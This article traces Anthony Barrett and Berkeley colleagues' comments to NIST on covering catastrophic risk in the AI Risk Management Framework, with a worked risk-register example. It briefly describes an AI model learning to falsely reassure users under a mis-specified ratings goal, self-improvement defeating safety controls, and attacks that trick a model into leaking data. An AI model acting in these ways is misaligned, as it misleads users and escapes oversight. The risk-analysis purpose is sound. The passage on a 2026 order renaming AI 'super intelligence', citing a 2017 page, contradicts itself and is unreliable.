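# Anthony Barrett's Comments to NIST on Catastrophic AI Risk, 2021 to the Present

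## Who is Anthony Barrett, and what was NIST writing?

Anthony M. Barrett is a risk analyst who works on artificial intelligence (AI) standards at the University of California, Berkeley. From 2021, he and a changing group of Berkeley colleagues wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, while it drafted its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The AI RMF is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. Among other things, the Berkeley group wanted it to cover catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that would cause very severe harm across a society or the world, even if the event is improbable. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. The group kept writing to NIST afterwards, when the agency took up generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

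### Barrett's route to AI standards

Barrett and Seth Baum launched the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, in 2011. Barrett was its Director of Research. According to Baum in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*, Barrett later left that position for a job at the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), Barrett and Baum modelled how an AI far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, lists a paper by Barrett on the value of information about global catastrophic risk.

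Barrett did his NIST work through the AI Security Initiative, a programme of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC). He signed the first letter, in September 2021, as a non-resident research fellow there, and the letters from April 2022 onwards as a visiting scholar. His contributor page at the online magazine Tech Policy Press, *Anthony M. Barrett*, gives his location as Washington, D.C., and his main focus as AI standards, including those for events with very high or catastrophic consequences.

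Barrett described the shift in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum in the spring of 2022, when NIST had just released its first full draft and the Berkeley group was preparing a reply. "Currently my main focus is the AI RMF and related standards development," Barrett wrote, and he singled out issues affecting AI safety and catastrophic risks. He also offered to talk with anyone in those fields who was preparing their own comments.

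### What "voluntary" means

NIST works on measurement and technical standards in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, fire and manufacturing. Congress directed the agency to develop "a voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI in the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2021, according to the legal note *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). NIST usually cites the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which is part of the same law.

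NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and does not prescribe a "risk tolerance", its term for how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. Existing laws and sector rules still apply. Where no established guidelines exist, NIST leaves each organisation to define a reasonable tolerance and then use the framework to manage and document its risks. Two companies could therefore both follow the AI RMF faithfully and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same system.

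Voluntary guidance can become binding when regulators borrow from it. The law firm Faegre Drinker pointed out, in *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022), that earlier NIST frameworks had served as a basis for state and federal regulations, such as New York's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial firms. This is only a precedent, since the AI RMF was still a draft when the firm was writing. A government department or a large company can also make use of a framework a condition of a contract, which leaves a supplier who wants the sale little choice. Even without a requirement, engineers and auditors who need a checklist will often start from one that a government agency has already published, and they are more likely to overlook whatever is missing from it.

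These possibilities explain why a group of academics would spend time on the wording of a document that carries no penalties.

### How the framework works

For NIST, risk combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. The first part of the AI RMF explains this way of thinking and lists the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: it should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The second part holds what NIST calls the Core, which sorts the work of risk management into four functions:

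- **Govern**: set the policies and responsibilities under which the organisation manages AI risk.
- **Map**: establish the context in which a system will operate, and identify its risks.
- **Measure**: assess those risks.
- **Manage**: decide what to do about them, and act.

Govern applies across the whole organisation and at every stage. An organisation can apply the other three functions to a particular system at a particular point in its life. NIST divides each function into categories and each category into subcategories, which are numbered outcomes such as Map 1.1 or Measure 2.7. Much of the correspondence between Berkeley and NIST concerns the wording of individual subcategories.

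For example, a bank that wants to offer its customers a chatbot would decide under Govern who is responsible for the chatbot and who may stop it. Map 1.1 covers understanding and documenting how people will use the system. In its 2022 draft of the accompanying guidance, NIST advised readers to "collaboratively consider intended AI system design tasks along with unanticipated purposes." The bank's team would write down that the chatbot is for questions about balances and fees, that some customers will ask it for investment advice, and that a fraudster may try to get someone else's account details from it. The fraudster's attempt is a misuse case, a way someone could cause harm, intentionally or accidentally, by using or attacking a system.

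Map 5.1 covers impacts, so the team would next work out who would lose what if the fraud succeeded. Under Measure 2.7, which covers security and resilience, testers would attempt the fraud themselves. Manage 1.3 covers responses to risk. NIST's second draft, quoted in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), gave the options as mitigating, transferring, sharing, avoiding or accepting a risk. The bank might mitigate the risk by making the chatbot verify a customer's identity, or avoid it by giving the chatbot no access to accounts.

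Each subcategory is only a sentence or two long, and a team that reads "identify impacts" may not know where to begin. NIST therefore publishes a companion, the Playbook, which explains the activity in each subcategory and lists suggested actions, points to document, and further reading. The Playbook is easier to change than the framework. In 2023, NIST committed to reviewing and integrating comments on the Playbook twice a year, whereas it expected to formally review the AI RMF itself no later than 2028. NIST could still add suggestions to the Playbook that were too late or too detailed for the main text.

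NIST wrote the AI RMF for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors, without any particular use in mind. A profile adapts it to one kind of technology, sector or use. For example, NIST has issued a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. Other organisations can write profiles too, and the Berkeley researchers published one for general-purpose AI in November 2023.

### Foundation models and their developers

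The bank in the example would probably build its chatbot on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and usable for many applications, rather than train its own model. The organisation that makes the foundation model is the upstream developer, and the bank, which builds an application on it, is a downstream developer. *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) illustrated the distinction with GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI. OpenAI was upstream, and anyone building applications on GPT-3 was downstream.

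The distinction matters for a framework organised around how a system is used, because the upstream developer may not know what those uses will be. It also matters for systemic risk, the risk of harm that builds up or spreads across many users, systems or sectors. If fifty banks build on the same model, a fault in that model can affect all fifty. A later term in the correspondence, "dual-use foundation model", means a model capable enough at dangerous tasks to pose a serious risk to security or public safety.

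### The drafts and the letters

NIST wrote the AI RMF in public. It first issued a request for information to get advice before drafting, then published a short concept paper and two full drafts. The table lists these steps beside the Berkeley group's letters.

| NIST's step | Date | Comments due | The group's letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information | 29 July 2021 | 15 September 2021 | 15 September 2021 |
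| Concept paper | 13 December 2021 | 25 January 2022 | January 2022 |
| Initial draft | 17 March 2022 | 29 April 2022 | 28 April 2022 |
| Second draft and first draft of the Playbook | 18 August 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 28 September 2022 |
| AI RMF 1.0 | 26 January 2023 | – | – |
| First complete Playbook | 30 March 2023 | – | – |
| Request for information under Executive Order 14110 | 21 December 2023 | 2 February 2024 | 1 February 2024 |

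Most of the publication dates come from NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), a chronology the agency has kept up to date. In August, NIST (2021) published a second notice extending the first deadline to 15 September, and the group used all of that time. When the concept paper came out, NIST (2021) said it aimed to release version 1.0 in early 2023, which it did. It also held three workshops, in October 2021, March 2022 and October 2022.

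According to NIST's announcement of the initial draft, Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of its Information Technology Laboratory, coordinated the agency's AI work. The group addressed its letters to her. The second draft of the framework came out in August 2022 with an incomplete Playbook. A NIST spokesperson told the news site FedScoop that the Playbook had guidance for two of the framework's four functions and that the agency was still working on the others (*NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*, 2022). The group's letter of 28 September 2022 therefore dealt with a nearly final framework and a half-finished Playbook.

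According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed to it over 18 months. So a passage in the final text that matches a Berkeley request may be due as much to someone else's letter or to NIST's own staff.

The last letter in the table concerns work that NIST took on under Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order gave NIST several new tasks, including writing guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. NIST (2023) asked the public for help with these tasks in December, and the group replied the day before the deadline.

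Version 1.0 is still the published framework, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes above its online copy of the text. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is also replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The framework has so far kept its name, and NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists it as the "AI Risk Management Framework".

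### Who signed the letters

Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke signed comments with Barrett in September 2021, April and September 2022, and February 2024. Newman led the AI Security Initiative, where Barrett was based, and Nonnecke directed the CITRIS Policy Lab, a technology policy group at the university. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral candidate at the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, also signed both of those 2022 letters.

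Others signed only one letter each. Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Caroline Jeanmaire, both of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Ifejesu Ogunleye, a graduate researcher at the AI Security Initiative, signed the first. Richmond Wong, a postdoctoral scholar at CLTC, signed in April 2022. Evan R. Murphy and Krystal Jackson, both research fellows at the initiative, signed the letter on the executive order, *Response to NIST Request for Information* (Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke, 2024).

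Barrett's name comes first on all four letters, and the 2022 letters list him as the contact, but they are not necessarily his views with other people's endorsements attached. Nonnecke's institute, CITRIS, presented the first letter in *NIST's AI risk management framework should address key societal-scale risks* as the response of Nonnecke "and her UC Berkeley colleagues", including Barrett. That letter also dealt with democracy, security and human rights, which are some way from Barrett's specialism. The signatories did not mark who had contributed which passage.

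The same caution applies to the group's research. In May 2022 Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, and Barrett announced a working paper in *Actionable-guidance and roadmap recommendations for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The paper, co-written with Newman and Nonnecke, covered catastrophic risk more fully than a letter to NIST allowed. The requests and arguments in the letters and the paper therefore belong to the group, though Barrett spoke only for himself in his forum comment about his main focus.

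## Why did the group want catastrophic risks covered, and how would a company look for them?

In its first letter, in September 2021, the Berkeley group used Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's definition of a global catastrophe as a serious event on a global scale, such as one that causes millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in losses. The most immediate danger the group described was that a foundation model could fail in the same way in several critical services at once. It also cited research suggesting that AI could make nuclear war more likely by making nuclear forces less stable. In the longer term, it expected more capable systems to be harder to control.

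Across its letters of 2021 and 2022, the group gave five arguments for covering catastrophic risks in a general risk framework rather than leaving them to someone else.

### Uses nobody planned

A developer who assesses only the intended use of a system will miss whatever else people do with it. In one passage of its request for information, NIST wanted the framework to cover secondary uses and misuses, but in another it mentioned only intended uses. In April 2022 Barrett and colleagues objected to the singular nouns "use", "purpose" and "task" in the first full draft of the framework, because they could lead readers to think a system has only one. They thought this would hide good opportunities as well as risks.

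The gap widens as models become more general. In 2021 the group gave the example of GPT-3, which equalled or beat some systems tuned for a single task. The group therefore proposed that NIST add an assessment of "generality", the range of tasks a system can be used for or adapted to. A system not assessed for generality would count as less trustworthy. A highly general system would need a deeper risk assessment over a longer period, repeated more often.

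The Future of Life Institute (2021), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made the same proposal in the same round of comments. It suggested that an assessment might reflect whether a system can handle a task after seeing few or no examples, work across different types of data, or improve itself. It also argued that people should be able to calculate a system's risk without knowing for certain how it will be used.

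People clearly put general models to unplanned uses, but the proposed remedy was less convincing. It needed a test that was quick and inexpensive for narrow systems and accurate for general ones, and the group could cite only early academic work. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) listed generality among the ideas that might need more research before NIST could even plan for them. In the meantime, it offered a rougher sorting into a few large general-purpose models, the narrower applications built on them, and the many small stand-alone systems. A company can usually tell which of these it has without measuring anything.

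### Why not wait and adapt?

NIST described its first full draft as "designed to be responsive to new risks as they emerge" rather than to list every known risk in advance. Barrett and colleagues accepted that adapting is often the right way to handle large uncertainties that nobody can reduce, but they considered it inadequate on its own for identified hazards with catastrophic and irreversible effects. A bank whose chatbot misquotes a fee can correct the chatbot and refund the customers, but adapting after a failure is too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

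This argument covers only hazards that someone has already identified, and it doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to identify one. A fault that spreads to every bank using the same model is easy to foresee. But researchers disagreed about whether a much more capable system might escape human control, and a company could reasonably ask whether that hazard counted as identified.

The group also argued in 2021 that the first version of the framework should cover long-term risks because near-term decisions could affect them. It added that companies should look further ahead than usual because AI capabilities sometimes arrive much sooner than most researchers expect. The group did little to show that present decisions affect later risks, but it is easy to imagine how they could. For example, a company that builds its products around a model with free access to the internet will find it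 expensive to withdraw that access. Jihao Chen of the company Parity AI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute made a more practical version of the point at NIST's March 2022 workshop, where they said that dealing with a risk early costs less than dealing with it late.

Guidance about future systems can turn out to be wrong. In its research paper, the group tried to limit this danger by recommending for immediate use only guidance that it expected to hold up for about ten years.

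### A precedent in NIST's security guidance

The group also told NIST that the agency had already addressed catastrophic effects in earlier guidance. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework refers readers to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, which refers them to SP 800-30, a guide to risk assessment. Table H-3 of that guide is a scale for rating an event's impact, on which "high" means a "severe or catastrophic adverse effect" on an organisation's operations or assets, on individuals, on other organisations or on the nation. The group cited the table in April 2022 and again in UC Berkeley's response to the second draft that September.

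The precedent is real but limited, because harm to a single organisation can count as catastrophic. NIST gives four examples of a catastrophic effect: an organisation can no longer perform one of its primary functions, it suffers major damage to its assets, it suffers a major financial loss, or people die or receive life-threatening injuries. A fire at one company's data centre could qualify. In FIPS 199, a related standard for rating the security needs of information systems, NIST (2017) applies the same phrase to an organisation's operations and assets and to individuals, but not to the nation.

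The table shows that NIST was willing to use the word "catastrophic" in guidance for ordinary organisations and to include national effects on the scale, but not that it had worked out how to recognise a catastrophe for society. Barrett and colleagues in effect conceded this when they adapted the table for AI, since they had to write their own list of factors that could lead to such a catastrophe.

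### Harm that falls on others

The group also argued that companies tend to overlook catastrophic risks. In 2021 it wrote that a company's designers may see improbable or society-wide harms as outside the company's responsibility or beyond its usual time horizon. Companies also have limited money for identifying risks, and standard methods are better developed for common events. NIST's draft Playbook entry on rating impacts referred to "likelihood" where it apparently meant "likelihood and magnitude". UC Berkeley's researchers pointed out that a team that considers only likelihood will overlook events that are rare but very harmful.

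To persuade companies to look anyway, the group appealed to the companies' own interests. A company that harms society can suffer a damaged reputation, lost sales or legal liability. This is a good argument for moderate harms, but it gets weaker as the harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth $5 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected cost to society is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 million. A board that considered only the company's interests would therefore spend far too little on prevention.

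This is also the main objection to putting catastrophic risks in voluntary guidance, and the group raised it in its first letter. NIST's Privacy Framework, also voluntary, reminds companies that they can lose customers over privacy failures. The group quoted a report for CLTC in which Yeung argued that such reminders might not be enough for AI, which could physically hurt people or violate fundamental values. Yeung argued that NIST should add "more stringent elements". The group suggested supplementing the AI framework with structured audits and, in high-risk settings, certification before deployment.

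An audit protects the public only if someone can require it and act on the result, so these supplements would need backing from someone with that power. Barrett and colleagues pointed to insurers and courts as one possible source, since both may expect a developer to show reasonable use of NIST's guidance as part of due care, the ordinary caution the law demands. This gives a company a reason to follow the framework even when its own expected losses are small. But courts mostly act after the damage is done, and insurers can only price risks they can estimate.

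### Listing the uses and misuses

NIST had indicated it was open to covering catastrophic risks but needed practical instructions as well as principles. The group assumed the agency lacked the resources to write detailed instructions, so members drafted them themselves in *Actionable Guidance*, the working paper that Hendrycks and Barrett announced in May 2022. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded the work. The group revised the paper in February 2023 to match version 1.0 of the AI RMF.

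The example below applies the group's steps to an invented company, the upstream developer that supplies the bank's chatbot. The company sells access to a language model and intends its customers to use the model to answer questions from the public.

The company begins by listing other beneficial uses that it might want to pursue or that its customers might try without asking. Barrett and colleagues suggested brainstorming, reading about the uses of other AI systems, and looking at what competitors do. The company's staff realise that customers will also use the model to write software and summarise medical notes. A mistake in a medical summary could do much more harm than a mistake about bank fees, so the model's overall risk is higher than it seemed from the intended use alone.

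The team next looks for misuse cases, using red-teaming and threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. It can draw on catalogues of known attacks and failures published by Microsoft, NIST and the research organisation MITRE. The company should also give staff and outsiders a protected way to report problems. For each misuse case, the team notes whether someone would be attacking the model or using it to attack something else. A customer who tricks the model into revealing another customer's data is attacking the model, while a fraudster who has it write thousands of personalised scam messages is using it to attack other people. These cases need different defences, because the company can harden the model against the trick but has to watch how its customers behave to catch the fraudster.

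Barrett and colleagues also said that staff from product development, operations, user experience, policy and ethics should work on both lists. Security staff should help with the misuses, and marketing and sales staff with the beneficial uses. The company may add researchers, who know what the model can do, and outsiders, who may notice problems that the staff miss. It should look for misuse cases at every major stage, from planning to retirement, and revisit both lists at important milestones or at least once a year, whichever comes first.

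The company also decides in advance what would make it reassess sooner. The group's two examples were a safeguard that stops working as expected and much more powerful AI arriving earlier than anyone expected.

All this takes time, and most AI systems do not need it. The group aimed this part of the guidance at organisations that already carry out substantial risk assessments and at those with potentially high-risk systems. Other organisations could turn it into a few screening questions and do the full exercise only for the systems those questions identify.

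### Looking for severe harm to society

The team now asks what each use and misuse could do, and to whom. The group's checklist starts with the company itself, then covers other organisations, individuals, vulnerable groups and society. Under society, the team considers damage to critical infrastructure, the economy, national security, democratic institutions and the environment. It then rates each impact from "very low" to "very high" on the adapted version of Table H-3.

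To help the team recognise a possible catastrophe, Barrett and colleagues added factors that could lead to one. The invented company's model has several:

- **Correlated failures.** If fifty banks use the model, a faulty update could misdirect payments at all of them on the same day. The damage would be worse if hospitals and power companies also relied on it.
- **Many high-impact uses.** The company has already found medical and software uses that it did not plan, and there are probably others.
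- **Mis-specified goals.** Developers often train a system towards something they can measure in place of what they want. If the company trains its model to earn high ratings from customers, the model may learn to reassure people whose accounts are in trouble.
- **Recursive improvement.** The model writes software, so engineers could use it to improve the code that trains its successor. The group worried that repeated rounds of this could produce unexpected abilities and make safety controls fail.

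The group also wanted companies to look for systemic risks, which are easy to miss in a test of one system on one day. It took five kinds from Mallah's remarks at the March 2022 workshop and from the Future of Life Institute's comments on NIST's first full draft:

- **Accumulated risk:** small harms add up over time to a major one.
- **Accrued risk:** a severe event is unlikely in the short term but becomes fairly likely over a longer period.
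- **Correlation risk:** many users or copies of a system make related decisions, and together these cause a harm that ordinary tests do not reveal.
- **Latent risk:** the harm is slight or absent at release and appears later, when conditions or uses change or a larger version gains new abilities.
- **Compounding risk:** the harm appears only in combination with another problem or an unexpected condition.

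These kinds can overlap. The institute had a sixth kind, adversarial risk, in which someone crafts inputs to make a system fail. The group kept it off the list but noted that companies could rate such attacks on the same impact scale.

The institute had already argued in 2021 that polarising content from a recommendation algorithm can matter for a whole society even if only 0.1% of the people who receive it respond badly. On a service with a billion users, 0.1% is a million people.

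A small yearly risk accrues over time. Suppose the model has a 1% chance each year of causing a severe failure, independent of other years. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is about 18%. A team that looks only one year ahead will see a 1% risk every time it checks and may accept it every time. The group therefore told companies to ask whether their answers would change over a period longer than the next year.

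### Human rights and the risk register

In a separate step, the company checks the model against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, using questions that Barrett and colleagues wrote for particular articles. Under Article 2, on discrimination, the team asks whether biased data could lead the model to treat some people unfairly. Under Article 12, on privacy, it asks whether someone could use the model for surveillance. If the team finds a problem, the company should act on it, check that the action worked, and give the people affected a way to complain and obtain a remedy. The group included this step partly because catastrophes often harm disadvantaged people most.

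The results go into the company's risk register, a running list of known risks and what the company is doing about each. The invented company's register might include these entries:

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudsters use the model to write personalised scams | High | Likely | Forbid the use and monitor accounts |
| A faulty update misdirects payments at fifty banks | High or very high | Unknown | Release updates to a few banks first |
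| The model gives worse answers to people writing in a second language | Moderate | Measurable by testing | Test before release and take complaints |
| Engineers use the model to improve its successor, with unexpected results | Possibly very high | Unknown | Reassess before each new model |

The group insisted that companies keep entries whose probability they cannot yet measure, like the second and fourth, especially if the harm could be catastrophic. In April 2022 it had also recommended reviewing the register periodically as new information comes in.

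The company then uses the register to decide what to allow. The group based this approach on OpenAI's. OpenAI listed possible misuses when it announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and later prohibited certain uses of GPT-3. A company should also tell customers and other outsiders about the risks it has found, but leave out details that would help an attacker.

### What the company must judge for itself

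The method gives a company a better list of risks but not their probabilities, which can decide the outcome of the assessment. If the yearly chance of a severe failure in the earlier illustration were 0.1% instead of 1%, the chance over 20 years would be about 2% instead of 18%. For a failure that has never happened, a team may have no data to help it choose between the two yearly figures.

The impact scale is also coarse at the top. Because NIST counts a loss of life as catastrophic harm, an accident that kills one person can get the same "high" rating as one that kills thousands. "Very high" means only that an event has several catastrophic effects. To address this for the most general models, Barrett and colleagues suggested that developers also consider estimating possible deaths or lost years of healthy life, which can show that one scenario is orders of magnitude worse than another.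 Missing data is again a problem for such estimates.

The method also does not define when a risk is too high to accept. The group assumed that each organisation would already have criteria for that. In April 2022 it had asked NIST for example thresholds, perhaps drawn from the European Union's draft AI Act, but by September UC Berkeley's researchers accepted that the details of risk tolerance would depend on context. The paper gives one example of a threshold, under which a company might refuse to develop or deploy an advanced AI agent that could cause physical harm and had a "substantial chance" of pursuing the wrong objective in a way that nobody could adequately prevent or detect. The rule does not specify whether, for example, a 2% chance would be substantial.

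The Future of Life Institute considered this kind of judgement inherently subjective and asked NIST to have companies document how they weigh a system's benefits against its risks. It also wanted NIST to state that companies should not simply subtract the risks from the benefits. A written record would let an auditor see that the invented company had guessed about its faulty update, and who would bear the loss if it guessed wrong, though it would not make the guess more accurate.

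## Which of the group's requests appear in AI RMF 1.0?

AI RMF 1.0 contains many of the Berkeley group's small edits, some almost word for word. It does not contain the group's proposals for assessing the generality of AI systems or for giving example risk thresholds. It has one sentence on catastrophic risk, which NIST wrote and the group asked NIST to keep.

### The sentence on catastrophic risk

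The wording that the group tried to save in 2022 probably came from the Future of Life Institute. In its 2021 comments, the institute told NIST that some effects of AI were especially hard to evaluate because they were "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". It wanted the framework to emphasise the alignment of advanced AI (getting a system to pursue what its designers intend) and the combined risk from unlikely but severe effects.

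That December, NIST put nearly the same passage in its concept paper. It dropped the institute's mention of existential risks but kept the mention of catastrophic ones, along with "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". NIST said the paper incorporated responses to its request for information, and the institute had submitted one.

ACM USTPC, a US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, agreed with the passage in its comments but doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough to create trust. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed the passage in its *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022) as a step towards making such ideas mainstream.

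NIST nevertheless left it out of the first full draft in March 2022. The draft covered risks that are latent now and may grow as AI systems evolve, but not catastrophe or alignment. In April, Barrett and colleagues asked the agency to adapt the old passage or insert it whole. They thought recent general-purpose models, such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, had made the subject more pressing. The Future of Life Institute also asked NIST to bring back catastrophic risk.

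In its second draft, in August, NIST instead wrote that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" in some cases where a system presents the highest risk, including where "catastrophic risks are present". This sentence was stronger than the concept paper in one respect, because it recommended stopping work. But it did not mention alignment or explain how to find improbable catastrophes before they happen. In September, UC Berkeley's researchers asked NIST to keep the sentence, and argued that there was broad agreement on giving such risks the highest priority.

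NIST kept the provision on stopping development and deployment in version 1.0 but changed when it applies. In the second draft, it applied to systems presenting "the highest risk". It now applies to systems presenting "unacceptable negative risk levels", with catastrophic risk as an example. Elsewhere, NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so this provision is the closest the agency comes to setting a limit.

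The other change is that version 1.0 allows work to resume once the risks are "sufficiently managed", where the second draft said "sufficiently mitigated". Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but NIST also lists transferring and accepting a risk as ways to respond to it. A company could therefore argue that it had managed a catastrophic risk by insuring against it, though an auditor could reply that this was not sufficient.

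The word "catastrophic" appears nowhere else in version 1.0. NIST does not define it or say how likely a catastrophe has to be before the risk counts as "present". The hypothetical model developer in the earlier example should stop work if a 1% yearly chance is enough, but can carry on if the catastrophe has to be likely.

In 2021, the UC Berkeley researchers also asked for guidance on identifying risks that are novel, improbable, systemic or beyond a company's usual time horizon. AI RMF 1.0 states on its first page that AI risks can be long-term, improbable or systemic, but none of its subcategories specifically covers identifying such risks.

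### Ten requests compared

The table compares the group's requests with the wording of NIST's drafts and version 1.0. "Adopted" means that the final text matches the request, whatever led NIST to make the change.

| Request | Draft wording | Version 1.0 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use plurals such as "uses" and "purposes" | "Intended purpose" (Map 1.1) | "Intended purposes" | Adopted, with a few singulars left |
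| Add other potentially beneficial uses to Map 1.1 | Not mentioned | "potentially beneficial uses" | Adopted |
| Add misuse cases to Map 5.1 | "Potential positive and negative impacts" | Impacts based on "expected use" and "past uses" | Not adopted |
| Mention abuse and misuse under security | "unexpected or adversarial use" | "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)" | Adopted |
| Measure all "identified risks" (Measure 1.1) | "the most significant risks" | Risks listed under Map, "starting with the most significant" | Partly |
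| Plan responses to all "identified risks" (Manage 1.3) | "the most significant risks" | "the AI risks deemed high priority" | Not adopted |
| Require evidence of safety before deployment | "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" (Measure 2.5) | "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be safe" (Measure 2.6) | Adopted |
| Add a column for harms to society or the environment | Harms to people, organisations and systems | Text names society, the environment and the planet, but the figure has no separate column | Partly |
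| Give example risk thresholds | "does not prescribe risk thresholds or values" | "does not prescribe risk tolerance" | Not adopted |
| Assess a system's generality | No such assessment | No such assessment | Not adopted |

AI RMF 1.0 includes only part of what the group asked for on misuse. Besides the words added under security, NIST's introduction to the Map function now includes anticipating the risks of using a system "beyond intended use". But no subcategory tells a team to list misuse cases. Map 5.1 refers teams to past uses of similar systems and public reports of incidents. A bank could learn about familiar chatbot frauds from these, but it might miss one that nobody has tried yet.

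The two requests about "identified risks" concerned a change NIST had made between drafts. In March 2022, NIST wanted organisations to measure and respond to all the risks they had listed, which it called "enumerated" risks. By August, it had narrowed both subcategories to the most significant risks. The group objected that a company might be able to reduce several lesser risks cheaply, and argued that it should at least decide what to do about each risk it had found.

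The invented model developer had such a risk on its register, because its model gave worse answers to people writing in a second language. The company rated this as a moderate harm. Under the final Measure 1.1, it would start by measuring bigger risks, but it should document any risks that it will not or cannot measure. Under Manage 1.3, it need not plan a response to the moderate harm. Version 1.0 also adds a subcategory, Manage 1.4, under which the company should still document the harm along with any other unmitigated risks to its customers and their users.

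The edit on safety testing made the framework more consistent, since NIST had already written in the second draft that organisations should test AI systems before deploying them. In version 1.0, NIST also added the condition that the remaining risk not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. The organisation usually sets that tolerance itself, so a company willing to accept more risk can meet the condition more easily.

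NIST says it prescribes no risk thresholds because acceptable risk is "highly contextual". It did add that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention, but this only ranks them above other risks, and an organisation still has to decide what chance of death is too high.

NIST's term "generalizability" means something different from "generality" in the group's proposal, so its use doesn't show that NIST accepted the proposal. NIST defines generalizability as a system's ability to keep performing well in different circumstances. A system that only reads X-rays would be highly generalizable if it worked equally well in every hospital, but it would have very little generality because it does one task.

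In an appendix to version 1.0, NIST warns that failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict. NIST also notes that the developer of such a model and a company that deploys it may see different risks. The group had wanted NIST to draw this distinction more clearly. Version 1.0 also allows for profiles on technologies used across many sectors, such as large language models.

NIST sometimes responded to criticism by deleting the text. The first full draft had a confusing sentence about risks with a low probability in the short term but a "high likelihood for adverse impacts". The group proposed saying instead that such risks could do very great harm if they occurred, while the Future of Life Institute had praised NIST for including the sentence. NIST deleted it, which removed the confusion but also a possible place to explain why rare events matter.

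NIST had used the group's research before the September letter. The draft Playbook of August 2022 listed the working paper on high-consequence risks as a reference for Map 5.2, which then covered the likelihood and magnitude of impacts. The group thanked NIST and asked it to cite the paper under Map 1.1, Map 5.1 and Govern 4.2 as well. The group also offered several pages adapted from the paper for use in the Playbook.

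### Who else asked for these changes?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, made similar requests in the same round as the Berkeley group's April letter. Its *Submission to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* recommended more emphasis on improbable, high-impact risks, especially catastrophic ones. It also asked NIST to add "Misuse/Abuse" as a characteristic in its scheme and alignment with human values as a guiding principle. GovAI also quoted the concept paper's passage on catastrophic risk. NIST adopted neither addition, but version 1.0 mentions misuse, which partly meets both GovAI's request and Berkeley's.

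The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Barrett co-founded, concentrated on the definition of risk. In 2021 it recommended multiplying the probability of an event by its consequences, and counting consequences for society as well as the organisation. For the $5 billion company in the earlier example, this would raise the expected loss from at most $5 million a year to about $1 billion.

NIST's final definition also combines probability with magnitude, and it lists society among those that can be harmed. But NIST says it adapted the definition from an international standard and a US government circular, so NIST did not need the institute's letter to arrive at it.

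The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also offered support. In *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, Chaudhari used the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate the danger of not preparing for rare events. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, praised the second draft for describing AI risks as "high- or low-probability, systemic or localized" and hoped NIST would keep this description, which it did in AI RMF 1.0.

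Some other commenters made requests that were not about catastrophic risk. Amazon Web Services wanted the second draft to emphasise that "with proper controls AI systems can have positive impacts". The American Civil Liberties Union wanted more guidance on whether to build or deploy a system at all, including whether something other than AI would do the job. That guidance would also help a company decide to abandon a dangerous system.

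### How much did the letters influence NIST?

The best evidence that the group influenced AI RMF 1.0 is a minor edit that made almost no difference to what a company should do. In the second draft, NIST wrote that organisations "will want to identify and track emergent risks". The group commented that this "may not be the most accurate" and suggested writing that organisations' risk management efforts "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking" such risks. Version 1.0 has the suggested phrase. NIST could have corrected the sentence in many other ways, so it very probably took the wording from the group's letter.

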